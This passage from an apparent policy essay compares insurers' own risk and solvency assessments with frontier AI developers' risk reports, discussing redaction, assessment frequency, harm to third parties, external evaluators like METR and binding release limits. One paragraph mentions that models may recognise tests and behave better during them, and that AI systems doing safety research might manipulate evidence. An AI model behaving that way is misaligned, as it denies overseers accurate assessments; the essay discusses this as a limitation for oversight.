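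Candour is at least as big a problem. Insurers write for a supervisor who keeps the report confidential, whereas developers publish theirs and so remove things first. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up. Insurers can also plead commercial sensitivity, but they can't make the argument about speeding others up. The ORSA's solution, a confidential report to an authority that can act on it, would address both concerns, and so far only the EU comes close to having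 such an arrangement for frontier models.

Other findings do not transfer to AI developers. An ORSA produces an amount of capital, and an insurer that is short can raise more. No developer could hold enough money to compensate for the harm of a pandemic that started with its model. A developer's remedies are delay, better security and restricted access, so its board can't calculate a shortfall by subtracting what the developer has from what it needs.

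An annual assessment would also be too infrequent. Anthropic completed training runs for three successive internal models between July and October 2026. According to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026), Michael Sellitto, who heads Anthropic's policy work in the Asia-Pacific region, said that internal models can be weeks or months ahead of what the public knows and may be the most dangerous. Anthropic's policy requires extra analysis within 30 days once the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but it may have trained the next model by then. One advantage of this speed is that assessments can be checked sooner. METR could question Anthropic's August assessment by November, whereas an insurer's projections can take years to prove wrong.

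Unlike floods, models may also affect the assessment itself. A model that can recognise a test may behave better during it, and Anthropic's Risk Report lists this among its limitations. Anthropic's policy warns that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, analysts should consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. The Risk Report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch mistakes but shouldn't count as an independent opinion.

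Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and most are subject to the same laws at the same time, nobody will be able to measure the effect of SB 53 the way Hills and colleagues measured the US mandate's. The case for or against these laws will therefore have to depend more on theory and on individual decisions.

### When the harm falls on others

The US studies suggest that insurers acted on their assessments when doing so benefited them, perhaps at their customers' expense. This matters more for AI, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no contract with the developer.

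Take an invented developer worth $1 trillion that would gain $2 billion by releasing a model now instead of spending months on better safeguards. If the early release led to a catastrophe, the total damage would be $10 trillion, but the developer could lose no more than it is worth. It profits from an early release if the probability of catastrophe is below

$$\frac{2}{1{,}000} = 0.2\%,$$

but, ignoring customers' gains, society is better off only if it is below

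$$\frac{2}{10{,}000} = 0.02\%.$$

Suppose the managers vaguely fear that the probability is 0.3%, so they delay releasing the model. A careful and honest assessment then puts it at 0.1%. They release the model, expecting a net gain of $1 billion, and society's expected loss is $8 billion. The assessment was accurate and changed a decision, so it would pass any version of the use test.

Real managers also want to avoid causing a catastrophe, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh more than profit. Anthropic must consider in its Risk Reports whether the benefits justify the risks to the world, but it also earns the revenue. Before it listed its shares in November 2026, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek newspaper report.

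Liability narrows the gap only for damage up to the developer's value. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have followed the rules. That would help with damage of $1 billion but can't do much about damage of $10 trillion.

### Planning duties, evaluators or limits

In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum argue that AI suits management-based regulation, a term that comes from Coglianese's work with David Lazer. They say that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules about what a system may do, and that such "guardrails" would soon be in the wrong place and would block useful discoveries. They prefer a "leash", by which the law requires firms to manage the risks of their systems but leaves them flexibility. A leash protects other people only while someone holds it firmly, so they also call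 for continued human oversight.

The history of Anthropic's policy supports their view of fixed rules. In 2024 the company dropped tests it had specified in advance, because they could miss new dangers or be stricter than necessary, and it has since struggled to define a single threshold. A legislature would probably have set worse rules and taken longer to correct them.

Their argument is weaker on what makes firms act, because a developer may not want to carry out its plan when the harm falls on others. Coglianese's earlier work with Lazer and with Nash gives reasons not to rely on planning alone. Insurers must also meet a capital requirement, so their self-assessments are not a precedent for relying on self-assessment alone. Amodei made a similar point about existing AI laws in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), calling transparency rules and similar measures "not enough".

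External evaluators are one way to check a developer's self-assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic cannot forbid METR to publish but can require it to remove information in categories agreed in advance. METR had worse terms when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing from it.

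METR had seen the data, and its disagreement over the research threshold shows that evaluators can say something the company has not. Sellitto compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank does not choose its supervisor, cannot redact the findings and must obey orders, while METR can only persuade. Anthropic's own policy requires a full outside review only if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold, or if the Trust asks for one. The first condition may not yet apply, because the November determination rested on future models.

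Binding limits would not depend on persuasion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that developers must slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he set out principles for a law. Besides the waiting period, he wants authorities to be able to block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if it poses an unacceptable risk or lacks safeguards to match its abilities. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period in the meantime. New internal models arrive every month or two, so 14 days would hardly slow it down, but 60 to 90 days probably would.

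A developer that asks for limits on itself deserves some credit and some scrutiny. Anthropic has already delayed a model, and a law would impose a similar burden on its competitors. Anthropic's draft bill was more modest than Amodei's essay. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the bill was meant to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this and objects that the bill would override state laws without setting a very strong federal standard. Cimino replied to such criticism that Anthropic would revise the text to leave states a larger role.

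The strongest objection to binding limits is that they can be too strict or too lax. A 90-day wait delays useful models, binds only developers within the law's reach, and gives no protection against a danger that takes longer than 90 days to find. The SCR has similar faults, which is why regulators added the ORSA. AI regulation started with the self-assessment instead, so there is still no external figure to compare with a developer's own view of its risks.
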